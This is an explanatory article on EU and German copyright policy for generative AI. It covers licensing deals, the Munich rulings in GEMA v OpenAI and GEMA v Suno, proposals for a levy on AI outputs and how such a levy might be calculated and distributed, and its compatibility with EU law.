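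Axel Springer, the publisher of *Bild* and *Die Welt*, signed a deal with OpenAI in December 2023 that covers training and summaries of its articles in ChatGPT. The price has not been published. News Corp's 2024 deal with OpenAI could be worth more than 250 million dollars over five years, including credits for OpenAI's services, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns. Payments under these deals are a poor measure of the value of training alone, because the publishers also supply current articles for the chatbot to display.

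Prices are clearest for books. In late 2024 HarperCollins asked some non-fiction authors to license selected titles for AI training for three years. Authors could refuse. The fee was 5,000 dollars per book, split equally between author and publisher. The 2,500 dollars was welcome to a writer whose book had stopped selling, but some others found it insultingly low for helping to train a possible competitor.

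None of this is strong evidence that the EU's opt-out creates a market. The two music deals settled American lawsuits, and HarperCollins and News Corp are American companies negotiating under American law. The threat of US damages and developers' wish for reliable access to good material may explain the deals just as well. Showing that Article 4 made the difference would require examples of European rights holders who opted out and were then paid, with no lawsuit to settle.

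The money goes first to whoever signs the licence, normally a record company or a publisher. How much reaches the musician or journalist depends on their contract. HarperCollins's equal split is publicly known, which is unusual. If a label receives a lump sum for its whole catalogue, a band on that label may have no way to find out how much its own songs contributed.

Most rights holders cannot take part in licensing at all. At a hypothetical price of one cent per image, a developer would owe 58.5 million euros for the 5.85 billion images in LAION's dataset, and a photographer with 1,000 of them would get ten euros. Negotiating her contract would cost both sides more than that. Refusing would not help her either, since a developer would not notice the loss of 1,000 pictures out of billions. Even companies may have less bargaining power than the law assumes. Schrepel (2026), in *The first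 AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that Szpunar's reasoning depends on publishers being able to bargain with Google, which no competition authority has found them able to do.

Collecting societies are the usual answer to this problem, and some already offer AI licences. Under the licensing model GEMA published in September 2024, providers of music generators would pay 30% of their net income, with a minimum based on how much music they generate. They would also pay a share when people later use the generated songs, for instance as background music. Suno charges ten dollars a month for 500 songs. If all of that counted as net income, the 30% share would be three dollars a month, or 0.6 cents a song. Publishing these terms was clearly not enough to get OpenAI and Suno to take a licence, since GEMA sued OpenAI in November 2024 and Suno in January 2025.

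VG Wort offers a more limited licence for companies that want to use texts in their internal AI systems. Nordic societies also license works for AI, although *Licensing works for AI* (2026), in the Norwegian journal *Lov & Data*, discusses whether their practices comply with the EU directive on collecting societies.

A collective licence of this kind lets people with no individual bargaining power negotiate together, but it still depends on a reservation of rights, which is why GEMA has reserved the AI rights in its members' works. Under the German proposal, that reservation could disqualify those members from the new statutory payment. GEMA would then have to choose between its own tariff and the statutory payment, or let each member decide.

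The table compares the two systems. The entries for the German proposal follow the press reports and Hubig's speech.

| | Present EU system | German proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for payment | A licence contract, which a developer needs if it wants to copy a work whose owner has opted out | An AI system generates content in the EU that competes with human work |
| Default if the rights holder does nothing | Developers may copy lawfully accessible works for free, and the rights holder gets nothing | Developers may still copy for free, but the rights holder shares in the payment |
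| Payer | The developer or provider that signs a licence | The provider of the generative AI service |
| Payee | The company, author or collecting society that grants the licence | Rights holders who have not opted out, through collecting societies |
| Proof needed | In a lawsuit over training, that the developer copied the work and that a valid, machine-readable opt-out was in place | No recognisable work in the output; the reports leave open whether a rights holder must show use in training |
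| Territorial reach | Copying that takes place in the EU; for training abroad, the law of that country | Content generated in the EU, wherever the training took place; the reports do not define where generation happens |

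## What have German court rulings shown about the limits of rules on training?

GEMA largely won both of its Munich cases, against OpenAI in November 2025 and against Suno in July 2026, under existing copyright rules. This makes the judgments weaker evidence for a new payment on outputs than they first appear. Supporters of the payment cite such cases to argue that rules on training fall short. They point to two real problems, the difficulty of proving use and training that takes place abroad.

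### GEMA v OpenAI: nine lyrics

The nine lyrics include "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken", according to Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling Of The Munich Regional Court (GEMA V OpenAI)*. GEMA could get ChatGPT to return complete lyrics, including those of "Männer", by asking simple questions, according to *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025) by SUISA, the Swiss music rights society.

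LG München I compared these answers with the original lyrics and accepted the comparison as proof that the models had memorised them. A short request for a lyric contains almost none of its words, so the prompt can't explain a close match. The court then classed memorisation as reproduction, because the model's parameters fix the lyric in a physical form and a user can make it perceptible with a prompt. The models were versions 4 and 4o, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

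The court found that the TDM exception covered neither the memorised lyrics nor their reproduction in the chatbot's answers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. Simple prompts also do not shift liability from OpenAI to the user, Thyagarajan reports in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*.

GEMA won an injunction, a right to information and damages against two companies in the OpenAI group. It lost on one point: the court rejected its claim that the chatbot violated the real songwriters' personality rights when it attributed altered lyrics to them (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025). OpenAI's appeal is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

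### GEMA v Suno: six pieces of music

The Suno case concerned music rather than lyrics, which made the copying harder to demonstrate. LG München I (2026) examined "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and the refrain of Lou Bega's "Mambo No. 5". For each song, GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics, the title and a general style, such as "Schlager" or "Disco, late 70s", but no melody, harmony or rhythm. They ran the same prompt four times for "Mambo No. 5" and 176 times for "Atemlos", with 338 runs across all the songs. GEMA then gave the court the output for each song that it thought showed the copying most clearly.

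Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the results, because a lyric's syllable count and stresses largely dictate the rhythm and the shape of the melody. The court disagreed, because the same words can become a slow ballad or a fast dance track, and they do not determine the pitch of the notes or the chords. Rerunning an unchanged prompt does not steer the model either, since the input and parameters stay the same.

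The court was right that repetition does not explain the match. Nobody gets most of a complex melody by luck in 176 attempts, and Suno did not claim the match was a coincidence. The number of attempts does matter for judging how often an ordinary user would receive such a close copy. GEMA said that other attempts had also produced infringing songs, but it did not submit them. The court rejected GEMA's claim that Suno made the songs available to users at times of their choosing, because somebody who may need 176 attempts cannot call up a song at will. It still found that Suno had communicated the songs to the public, because the service had about 2.2 million visitors in one month.

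The court judged similarity by playing every original and output at the hearing and studying sheet music from the parties' experts. It declined to appoint its own expert because the test is what an average listener recognises. The "Atemlos" output matched the original's key, tempo and four-part structure, and the melody of its refrain was almost identical. The "Daddy Cool" output differed more, with a simpler bass line and some changed notes and chords, but kept the original's question-and-answer pattern between verse and refrain. Borrowing even a small part can infringe if that part expresses the composer's own creativity.

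Suno also argued that its parameters could not store even 1% of the training data. That may be true, but GEMA had claimed only that the model contained these six pieces. The court found that it did, and that storing the model on servers in Germany therefore reproduced the pieces there.

As in the OpenAI case, the TDM exception did not protect the developer. The court accepted that the exception can cover copies made to assemble and convert training material, because those copies serve a later analysis. Extracting patterns from the material does not need permission. But a song that remains in the finished model serves no further analysis, and retaining it interferes with the composer's ability to exploit it. The court added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation with current technology, the exception does not cover training on protected works. If higher courts adopted that view, developers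 might need licences for far more works than they do now, and the free use of works that Germany's proposal builds on could largely disappear.

The court also held that Suno lacked the lawful access that the exception requires. Suno had taken the recordings from YouTube by getting around the "rolling cipher", a technique that hides the address of the media file to prevent downloads. The court did not have to decide whether the opt-out in the legal notice on GEMA's own website was valid for songs that Suno had copied from YouTube.

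The court held Suno responsible for the outputs as well, because Suno had chosen the training material and designed the model, and the prompts did not determine the music. The answer might differ if a user deliberately steered the system towards a copy with a series of leading instructions.

The injunction covers all six pieces, but the order to disclose revenue and pay damages covers only four, because one of the three co-writers of "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young" had not signed an agreement with GEMA for the case. This is a first-instance judgment, and it is unclear whether Suno has appealed. GEMA can enforce each of the injunction's four parts provisionally if it puts up €150,000 as security.

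### Whose law governs training in the United States?

Under an EU regulation, a court applies the copyright law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection. The Munich court therefore applied German law to the storage of Suno's model in Germany, to the service offered there and to the outputs. It applied American law to the copies made during training in the United States. Hubig's statement about the case, as Cornelißen reports it, is correct.

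But GEMA won on the American training too. The court found that Suno had infringed US copyright by downloading the songs, converting the files and making backup copies. It rejected Suno's defence of fair use, the American doctrine under which courts allow some unlicensed copying after weighing factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market. The injunction forbids copying these six pieces in the United States to train a music model.

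American law did not put GEMA at a disadvantage here. Under German law, the TDM exception could in principle have covered the same preparatory copies, although Suno would probably have lost that protection by circumventing YouTube's barrier. The case is therefore a poor example of a rights holder going unpaid because a developer trained its model abroad.

The Munich court rejected Suno's fair use defence, citing outputs that were substantially similar to the songs. Suno had relied on two American decisions, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, which it said had found training highly transformative (serving a substantially new purpose). A novelist whose books left no recognisable trace in a model's outputs could lose to that argument, because they would lack GEMA's best evidence. American courts also do not have to follow the Munich court's reading of American law.

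The novelist might not even be able to bring the American part of her claim in Munich. GEMA relied on a German provision that lets a collecting society bring claims over infringements in different places before one court, which the court interpreted to include infringements abroad. Only collecting societies can use this provision, so an author suing alone would need another basis for German jurisdiction over the training or have to sue in the United States.

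Even the part of the case governed by German law depends partly on where companies keep their servers. After the hearing, Suno told the court that it no longer stored any model weights in Germany, but the court disregarded the statement because it came too late. If the statement is true, GEMA could not make the same claim about storage in Germany against a future version of the model. Moving servers protects a provider less against claims over outputs, because users in Germany still receive the song and their devices make a temporary copy of it.

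### What a recognisable output proves

GEMA did not have to prove in either Munich case that the developer had trained on its works, because neither OpenAI nor Suno disputed it. The outputs instead served as proof that the models had retained the works. GEMA's victories therefore give little indication of what happens when a developer denies having used a book and its author has no recognisable output to show the court.

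The Suno judgment mentions that memorisation can also be detected by measuring how confidently a model predicts a work, much as Cooper and colleagues did with books. But this requires access to the model's probabilities, which the provider of a closed service normally controls. The method also finds only memorised works, so it would not help an author whose novel merely contributed to the model's general patterns.

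This favours famous works, because models probably memorise them more often. A songwriter with a hit is therefore more likely to find a recognisable output than one whose album sold 800 copies, though both may have contributed to the same model.

Better safeguards could make evidence of what a model has memorised even scarcer. Suno told the court that it had introduced filters against copyrighted lyrics and restrictions on artists' names. GEMA replied that Suno added these only after being sued, and that they affect what users receive, not what the model has memorised. If such filters work, users get fewer infringing songs, as copyright law intends. But rights holders lose their easiest way to show what the model contains, and the service can still generate just as many songs that compete with theirs.

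To win, a claimant needs proof that it holds the rights as well as evidence about the model. For the Suno case, GEMA signed additional agreements with songwriters or their representatives, and Suno challenged the validity of those agreements. GEMA also produced a power of attorney for one deceased composer and a will for another writer, and a witness testified about who had composed "Daddy Cool". This is feasible for six pieces of music but not for the millions of recordings in Suno's training data.

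### Could better rules on training solve these problems?

Legislators could make it easier to prove that a developer used a work without creating a payment on outputs. Some bills would introduce a presumption of use, under which a court would assume that a developer had used a work unless the developer showed otherwise. A disclosure duty would instead require developers to identify the works they used. VG Wort's Staats, in *Gesetzliche Regelungsansätze bei KI-Nutzungen urheberrechtlich geschützter Werke*, favours examining both easier proof and stronger transparency. He points to a copyright settlement by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, which came with a database where people can check whether particular works were used for training. In his view, this shows that AI providers can give such details.

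A rule on market access could cover training outside the EU by letting companies offer a model in the EU only if its training had met EU copyright standards. Germany also proposes that providers should have to prove this. That weakens Hubig's argument that a rule on training cannot reach other countries, because this part of the government's plan is meant to reach them.

Suppose a novelist has validly opted out and a Californian developer copies her books anyway. With a presumption, she would not need to find a recognisable sentence in a chatbot's answers. The market-access rule would apply her EU opt-out to the training. The developer would then have a strong reason to buy a licence. She might not be able to claim damages, since legislators could leave enforcement to a regulator. Either way, addressing her case would not require a payment on outputs.

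For a songwriter who has not opted out, the same measures would usually achieve very little. They would let him prove that the developer had used his songs, but EU law allows that use for free if the developer had lawful access to them. He would have a claim if the developer had obtained one of his songs unlawfully or, at least under the Munich rulings, if the model had memorised one.

Neither measure would cover competition from outputs that copy nothing recognisable, such as the new Schlager about a summer night in Hamburg. A songwriter who lost a commission to that song would have no claim against it, even with perfect records of the training data. Staats notes that some scholars already regard such an output as a use of the works in the training data, and one calls it a collective reproduction. He does not consider that position secure under current law, and the Munich judgments do not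 support it, because they depend on finding specific songs or lyrics in the outputs.

The difficulty of proving infringement is a poor argument for Germany's proposed payment. It mainly affects rights holders who opted out and suspect that a developer used their works anyway, since those who did not opt out usually have no infringement to prove. But the payment would go only to rights holders who leave their works free for training. Easier proof could therefore help the songwriters behind the two Munich cases more than the payment would, because GEMA has reserved their AI rights. The payment is better justified as compensation for lawful but unpaid use, or for competition that rights holders cannot challenge as infringement.

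## How would a payment on AI outputs be calculated and shared out?

The sum depends on whether providers are compensating authors for unpaid use of their works or for customers lost to AI systems. Payment for use should depend on how much providers used and whose work it was, while payment for lost customers should depend on what the systems generate and sell, even if a particular author's books contributed almost nothing. It is unclear from reports of the German statement which calculation the government has in mind. Two legal scholars, a VG Wort executive and GEMA had already published ideas for such a payment. They agree that collecting societies should have a role but disagree on most other points.

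### Earlier proposals

The earliest of these proposals, in Senftleben's *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (2023), was a levy on AI providers to finance social and cultural funds for authors. Senftleben's 2025 article, *Removing Copyright Obstacles to AI Training While Ensuring Author Remuneration*, turns it into a draft clause for an EU directive. A provider would owe a single equitable remuneration whenever literary or artistic output "has the potential to serve as a substitute" for a human author's work. The payment would be a share of the revenue from generative systems in literature and art, at a rate the article leaves open.

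Senftleben bases the levy on outputs because he wants developers to train on everything, including small and unfashionable repertoires, and pay only once a finished product earns money. He also wants the levy to make AI content more expensive. He writes that legislators could in theory set it high enough to offset AI's cost advantage over human authors.

In his 2026 article, Senftleben changes who gets the money. Providers, and possibly users, would pay a collecting society, which would distribute the money to authors and other rights holders, if necessary through the societies for each branch of the arts. He describes three ways the payment could relate to licensing. Legislators could add it to training licences, which would cost the AI industry most. They could abolish training licences and rely on the payment alone. Or they could link the two, so that every member of a collecting society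 receives a basic payment unless they sign an individual licence or withdraw their works from training.

The linked version closely resembles the two routes in the German statement, though this does not show where the government got the idea. Senftleben supports the linked version by arguing that licence money often reaches publishers but not authors. If a publisher calls its deal with an AI company a data supply agreement, it can argue that the income is not a licence fee to be shared with authors. Authors rarely sue because they fear nobody will hire them again. A basic payment would at least give them a figure to compare with what their publisher negotiated.

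Staats takes the opposite view of training and wants legislators to declare that the TDM exception does not cover it, so that every developer needs a licence. For outputs, he would give authors whose works were used in training a new exclusive right, limited by a statutory permission. Anyone could use an output that differed enough from every individual work, provided the training had been licensed. In return, authors would be entitled to flat remuneration, which only a collecting society could collect.

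In this model, the deployer pays. The AI Act defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. An advertising agency that generates a jingle for a client would therefore pay, but a teenager who makes a song for a friend would not. Staats suggests charging a percentage of the turnover the deployer earns from the output, arguing that this income exists only because protected works were used in training. He denies that authors would be paid twice, since the developer pays for training and the deployer pays for using the result.

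If the developer had not licensed its training data, the statutory permission would not apply, and the agency would infringe the new exclusive right by using the jingle. So the agency would need to know how the developer, an American company, had trained its model. The German plan avoids this problem by leaving training free and charging the provider.

GEMA's statement to the Bundestag in February 2026 is much less detailed. GEMA argues that where AI content competes directly with protected works and replaces them, creators should receive a reasonable share of the money. It wants the calculation to reflect how much AI content reaches the market and earns money, but it does not say who should pay or at what rate. Its main evidence is two studies that forecast income losses of 24% to 27% for people who make music. GEMA and its French counterpart SACEM commissioned one, and CISAC, the international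 association of collecting societies, commissioned the other. The forecasts are a reason to investigate the harm, but they depend too much on assumptions, and come from organisations too close to the claimants, to be used to set a tariff.

In *KI-Nutzung und Kreative* (2025), Josef Drexl of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition proposes that commercial providers and deployers in Germany pay a share of their turnover for making AI output possible there. Only authors would benefit, not publishers, regardless of whether an AI company had used their works. Drexl calls this benefit sharing and argues that AI displaces human works without copying them, so a payment for copying would miss the harm. According to heise online's *Legal scholars*, he sees the advantage of a flat levy as avoiding problems of proof and long negotiations. His model does avoid problems of proof, but German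 experience with another flat levy suggests that long negotiations may be harder to avoid than he expects.

### The private copying levy

German law has long charged companies for copying done by other people. When tape recorders became common in homes, songwriters could neither see nor stop private recording. The 1965 Copyright Act allowed the copying and put a charge on the equipment, an arrangement that Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Generative AI, Digital Constitutionalism and Copyright* (2023) calls the first levy system. People who buy a phone or a USB stick now pay the charge as part of the price.

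Under Section 54 of the Act, manufacturers owe the money if people use their type of device for permitted copying, and importers and dealers share the liability. Nobody has to show that the owner of a particular phone ever copied a song. Staats borrows this principle. In his model, it would be enough that developers typically train on works of a certain kind, so a novelist would not have to prove that a model contains her books.

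The ZPÜ, a joint body of the collecting societies, collects the levy on most devices. It negotiates framework agreements with industry associations, whose members get a discount, and publishes tariffs for everyone else. The law bases the amount on how much people actually copy with a type of device and requires it to be reasonable in relation to the device's price. If the two sides disagree, the arbitration board at the patent office can commission a survey of what people store and copy. The case can then go to the Higher Regional Court in Munich and the Federal Court of Justice.

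These disputes can be slow. The societies once asked for as much as €36 per smartphone. At the end of 2015 they settled with the industry association Bitkom on €5 per phone for its members, covering phones sold as far back as 2008. Negotiations over an AI tariff would probably start with a similar gap, and the companies involved would have at least as much money for lawyers. Legislators could shorten the dispute by writing the criteria for the tariff into the law, as Staats (2025) recommends in *KI Regelungsansätze*, or by setting a provisional rate that providers must pay while the case continues.

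The private copying levy brings in a few hundred million euros a year, although large back payments after settlements make individual years hard to compare. The ZPÜ deducts its costs before passing the money to its member societies, which deduct their own before paying recipients. GEMA's overall costs are roughly 15% of its income. In BFS's *Stellungnahme Urheber im Bereich Film zur DIW Econ-Studie* (2026), associations of film authors endorse the finding of a study for the justice ministry that private copying is an established and secure way of paying authors. They also want a direct claim to payment for AI use, because German law has special rules on film authors' rights.

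The precedent supports charging a few companies without requiring individual proof, but it is less helpful for setting the amount. Researchers can ask people how many songs they have copied to their phones, but to measure competition from an AI system, they would have to ask what people would have bought or commissioned without it, and many will not know.

### Who pays, and on what base?

Suppose a start-up in Hamburg sells a lyric-writing app that uses a language model rented from an American developer, and an advertising agency uses the app to write a jingle. The developer, the start-up and the agency all earn money from the jingle. According to Schwarzkopp, the German claim would be against providers of generative AI services, which most naturally means the start-up. Staats would charge the agency, and Drexl could charge several of the three.

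If all three paid 5% of their revenue, the charge would build up along the chain, because the agency's price already covers what it paid the start-up, and the start-up's price covers the rent for the model. Legislators would have to let each company deduct what its suppliers had paid, as with value added tax, or choose one payer. Charging the developer would require the fewest invoices, much like charging phone manufacturers, but the developer may have no EU office and may not know what its customers' apps are for. The start-up knows its customers and its product, so the service provider seems the best choice, with the developer paying only where it serves the public itself, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

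Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are hard to fit into any of these arrangements. A company that hosts such a model and sells access is a service provider like any other. But if a publisher runs one on its own computers to produce book covers, there is no service to charge and no subscription revenue to take a share of. Staats's proposal would cover the publisher as a deployer, but someone would have to estimate how much of a book's turnover comes from its cover. The German plan, as reported, might not cover this use at all, which would give large companies a reason to stop buying AI services and run open models in-house. Private users who run a model at home would probably not pay under any of the proposals, and collecting from them would cost more than it raised.

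The choice of base matters just as much. Revenue is easy to audit when a company sells one product. At a rate of 5%, Suno's subscription of 10 dollars for 500 songs would yield 50 cents a month, or a tenth of a cent per song. Auditing is much harder when a software company includes an AI assistant in an office package, because the company decides how much of the price to attribute to the assistant and would have an incentive to keep that figure low. A free chatbot without advertising has no revenue, so its provider would owe nothing for it under a simple percentage of revenue. Senftleben expects that providers could no longer offer free tools unless they paid the levy themselves, but that would not follow from a levy of this kind.

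A fee for each output would apply even to free services. At one cent per song, Suno would owe 5 dollars a month for the same subscriber, half the subscription price. The fee would also apply to failed attempts, so GEMA's 176 attempts at "Atemlos" would have incurred 176 fees for one usable result. For text, a fee per word would be higher for the minutes of a meeting than for a poem. As songs become cheaper to generate, a fixed fee would make up a growing share of their price, so legislators would have to keep revising it.

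A flat fee per user would be simple, but it would charge someone who generates one poem a year as much as a studio that generates hundreds of tracks a week. A share of revenue with a minimum for each active user would probably work best. GEMA's licence for music generators already combines a percentage with a minimum. The minimum reduces the loss to rights holders when a company gives the service away or hides its revenue in a bundle.

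### Which outputs compete?

The German plan would charge only for competing content, so a general chatbot's revenue would need to be divided between that content and its other outputs. Senftleben offers the most developed test. Under the 2026 version, the provider owes the payment if the output would be original enough for copyright protection had a person made it.

This test has the advantage of using a concept that courts already know. But the EU's threshold for originality is low, and the Court of Justice has accepted that an extract of eleven words can reach it. Long chatbot answers would often pass, including comic birthday verses that no poet would have been paid to write. So would much program code. The test measures whether an output resembles a work, not whether it takes anyone's income, so a dull product description might fail even if it replaces a copywriter.

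Nobody could apply the test to billions of outputs one by one, so in the 2025 article Senftleben considers a general assessment of the system sufficient. In his view, if a system can generate content resembling human literature or art, it has a substitution effect and its provider must pay. That works for a music generator, because nearly all of its outputs are songs. A general chatbot can also write sonnets, but its users may spend most of their time on emails, translations and spreadsheet formulas. If the ability to write sonnets were enough to count the chatbot's whole revenue towards the payment, the word "competing" would no longer limit what providers are charged for.

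GEMA's wording is narrower because it requires AI content both to compete with protected works and to replace them. Replacement is closer to the harm, but it is very hard to observe. The loss is visible when a café stops paying for licensed music and plays generated tracks instead. But a small firm that generates a logo may have dismissed a designer or may never have been able to afford one.

Legislators could instead list the types of content that count and estimate how much of a service's use each accounts for. The list would include songs, illustrations and fiction, but not translations of private letters. Cornelißen thinks advertising copy and generated images would plausibly qualify, in which case marketing and design departments would bear much of the cost. The provider could classify a random sample of requests, and an independent auditor could check the result under rules that protect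 users' privacy. Misclassifying individual outputs would matter little if the purpose is to divide a year's revenue. The main dispute would be over what goes on the list, and software companies would have an especially strong interest in keeping code off it.

### A hypothetical calculation

The following figures are invented. Suppose generative AI services earn €1 billion a year in the EU and 40% of that, or €400 million, comes from competing output. At a rate of 5% on the €400 million, providers would owe €20 million. If collecting societies deducted 10% for their costs and divided the remaining €18 million equally among 600,000 rights holders, each would receive €30 a year.

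The calculation multiplies revenue by the competing share and the rate, subtracts costs and divides by the number of recipients:

payment per holder = revenue × competing share × rate × (1 − cost share) ÷ number of holders

If legislators left out advertising copy, code and most everyday text, so that only 10% of revenue counted, each rights holder would receive €7.50 with everything else unchanged.

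| Share of revenue that counts | Rate | Providers pay | Left after 10% costs | Each of 600,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | €20 million | €18 million | €30 |
| 10% | 5% | €5 million | €4.5 million | €7.50 |
| 10% | 20% | €20 million | €18 million | €30 |
| 100% | 5% | €50 million | €45 million | €75 |

Cutting the competing share to a quarter costs rights holders as much as cutting the rate to a quarter. With the narrow definition, they would need a rate of 20% to get back to €30. Politicians could therefore announce a generous rate but cancel most of its effect through a definition that few people read. Providers would have good reason to concede on the rate and push for a narrow definition, especially if an authority could later revise the list without a new law.

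A narrow definition could reduce individual payments more than the table suggests, because some costs do not fall with income. A society must keep records and make payments for 600,000 people whether it distributes €20 million or €5 million. If costs stayed at €2 million, the narrow definition would leave €3 million, or €5 per person.

At the 30% that GEMA asks of music generators, the first case would produce €180 per person. But GEMA's rate is for a voluntary licence that includes permission to train on its repertoire, and it applies to services that generate little besides music. A payment from general chatbots would be unlikely to reach that rate. Higher revenue would raise the payment more. If the market were ten times as large, the broad definition at 5% would pay €300 per person, which is still well short of a living.

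### When rights holders leave

Staats expects almost every rights holder to opt out under the present rules, because staying in brings them nothing. A payment for those who stay in would change that, but he and Senftleben disagree about how to treat those who opt out. In Senftleben's linked model, an individual licence excludes the licensed works from the basic payment. The law professor Katharina de la Durantaye, whom Staats cites, also wants a payment on outputs only where there is no paid licence, and regards anything else as paying twice. Staats would let authors collect both licence fees and the payment on outputs.

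Whether providers should pay less when rightsholders leave the scheme depends on what the payment is for. If it pays for access to training material without separate licences, a provider that has to license a record company's catalogue separately can fairly ask for a reduction. If it compensates rightsholders for competition from AI outputs, there is no case for a reduction.

A reduction would also need a measure of what had left, and the number of rights holders would be a poor measure. Suppose 6,000 of the 600,000 rights holders in the example opt out. They make up 1% of rights holders but control 60% of the works that matter commercially. If the total payment fell by 1%, each remaining rights holder would still get €30. If it fell by 60%, each would get about €12, so a few large companies could decide what everyone else received. Keeping the total fixed would protect small rights holders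 from this, but a provider with many private licences would pay twice for some of the same material. Legislators might allow providers to deduct part of their licence fees, up to a limit, so that the common fund never disappeared.

### Dividing the money

Before authors can be paid, the collecting societies for music, text, images and film have to agree on their shares. Use in training looks like the fairest basis, but it is the hardest to apply. A developer could count how often each work appeared in its training data, if it kept good records. Payments based on this count would favour long and widely copied works, so a hit song on hundreds of lyrics sites would earn far more than an equally good song that nobody had copied. The count would also cover only what went into the model, not how much each work contributed to a particular output.

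Senftleben suggests dividing the money by genre. If users often ask for Schlager, a larger share would go to people who write it. Requests are easier to count than influences, but the result depends on how users phrase them, and some requests, such as "something cheerful", name no genre. The copyright scholars Christophe Geiger and Vincenzo Iaia, whom Senftleben cites, warn of imbalances in favour of very popular works and artists.

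The American copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson objects to collective licensing for AI more generally. With billions of works in the training data, she expects administration to use up much of the income and authors to receive very little. Senftleben replies that nobody needs to price each work. Societies could allocate money by genre and add it to payments they already make, which would keep the extra costs low. He is persuasive on the costs, because the societies already have payment systems and their members' bank details. He has no equally good answer on the small sums, since the average in the example would be €33 even if the societies deducted nothing for administration.

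Using market data would make distribution even cheaper. Drexl proposes, for instance, that a collecting society raise an author's payout by a fixed percentage for five years after publication. He concedes that EU and German rules on these societies would have to change, because they tie distribution to actual use. The method would favour people who already earn well. If a tenth of the 600,000 rights holders received 80% of ordinary payouts, each of those 60,000 would get €240 and each of the others less than €7. A novelist whose books came out fifteen years ago would get nothing, even if every model had trained on them.

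Equal shares avoid such gaps, but a person who has published one short story would receive as much as a full-time novelist. That would attract more claimants, some of whom would register texts written by an AI system. The societies would need a minimum requirement, such as a certain number of published works or some professional income. VG Wort already generally requires online texts to reach a minimum length and number of visits before it pays for them.

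Senftleben's original idea of social and cultural funds would avoid individual shares. With the narrow definition, €4.5 million could pay for 450 grants of €10,000, which would probably do more for literature and music than 600,000 transfers of €7.50. Staats rejects restricting the money in this way. He accepts that the restriction made sense for the "Goethe penny", an older German idea under which users of out-of-copyright works would have supported living artists. But AI companies use works that are still protected, and he thinks the rightsholders should get the money themselves.

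## Would a payment on AI outputs be compatible with EU and international copyright law?

Staats bases the case for the payment on the use of works still under copyright. Copyright payments normally depend on such a use, but it is hard to identify one in an output that resembles no particular work. When a chatbot writes a detective story that contains nothing recognisable from any novel, the last clear use of a novel happened during training, possibly in another country. Drexl adds that, under the Court of Justice's case law, a fair licence fee must bear a reasonable relation to the economic value of the use, which in his view limits such fees to outputs that reproduce a work.

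The EU can create a new kind of claim, but it has to decide what the claim is for. That decision affects how the Council votes, which treaties apply and whether American authors get a share.

### Three possible legal bases

The most conventional option is compensation for the training that Article 4 permits, with outputs used only to calculate the amount. The EU could add this to the 2019 Copyright Directive under its power to harmonise the internal market, which requires a qualified majority in the Council. Acting alone would be harder for a member state because, under the directive's recitals, states should not provide compensation for text and data mining. Recitals aren't binding in the way articles are, but courts use them to interpret a directive.

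Compensation for training also would not cover models trained outside the EU, an objection Drexl raises to combining a training exception with a payment for training. A developer that trained its model in California did not need Article 4, so there is no use under the EU exception to compensate. Attaching the payment to the distribution of AI systems in the EU would cover these models, but Drexl thinks it would then no longer work as compensation for the freedom to train.

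A new related right would avoid this problem. Related rights protect things other than authorship, such as recordings, and the EU created new ones for databases in 1996 and press publishers in 2019. Senftleben suggests a right over the "activation" of data derived from human works. Activation happens with every output, wherever the system was trained, because each prompt makes the system draw on parameters that training extracted from those works. Authors and performers would be entitled to payment for this use but could not forbid it.

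In *Recorded Artists Actors Performers* (RAAP, 2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the EU rule on payment for recorded music applies when the audience is in a member state. A directive on AI outputs could use the same test, so it would cover a user in Vienna even if the computer generating the output were in Virginia.

A related right of this kind would give authors income from ideas and styles that copyright does not protect. Under TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, copyright protects expressions and not ideas. The best reply is that a right to payment would not stop anyone from writing in a given style, and human songwriters would still owe nothing for learning from others. No court has ruled on such a right, but providers could also invoke the freedom to conduct a business under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and a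 court would then have to decide whether the burden was proportionate.

Activation is also a poor guide to whom to pay, because a model's parameters derive from Goethe's works as well as those of living novelists. Senftleben avoids this difficulty with another justification, under which the right belongs to the whole community of living authors and performers, who maintain and develop the common stock of forms that AI exploits. But that community includes authors who opt out, so this justification fits badly with a payment that excludes them.

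Drexl's benefit sharing does not depend on anyone using a work. He points out that EU law already gives authors a share of the income press publishers earn from their related right, and lets publishers share in authors' statutory payments. Both precedents are weaker than they seem, because the shared money was paid for the use of a text.

The third possibility is a levy outside copyright. If it counts as a tax on turnover, harmonising it requires unanimity in the Council, so a single government could block it. The EU could not rely on its power over cultural policy instead, because that power excludes harmonising national laws. It could argue that money paid to collecting societies rather than to a treasury is not a tax, but this is unsettled.

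Senftleben thinks member states are free to set their own rules for AI outputs, because the EU rules on text and data mining cover only inputs. That is plausible for a related right, but less so for a charge that is neither copyright nor tax. The EU's E-Commerce Directive generally prevents a member state from imposing its own requirements on online services based in another. This restriction exempts copyright and related rights, and the directive does not apply to taxation. A provider that serves Germany from Ireland could therefore challenge a German charge outside both categories.

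### Lessons from the private copying cases

The 2001 copyright directive allows states to permit private copying only "on condition that the rightholders receive fair compensation". The Court of Justice of the European Union quotes this condition in *Padawan SL v Sociedad General de Autores y Editores de España (SGAE)* (2010), the leading case on its meaning. Padawan sold blank discs and MP3 players in Spain. The collecting society SGAE demanded a levy on those Padawan had sold between 2002 and 2004, regardless of what customers did with them.

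The court held that fair compensation has the same meaning throughout the EU and must reflect the harm the exception causes. In principle the person who copies should pay, but a state may charge the companies that supply the equipment, since they can pass the cost on. It may not charge for equipment clearly reserved for business use.

In a 2015 Danish case about memory cards, the CJEU confirmed that a levy needs no proof of actual copying and added that states need not require payment where the harm is minimal (*A landmark decision from the CJEU on private copying levies*, 2015).

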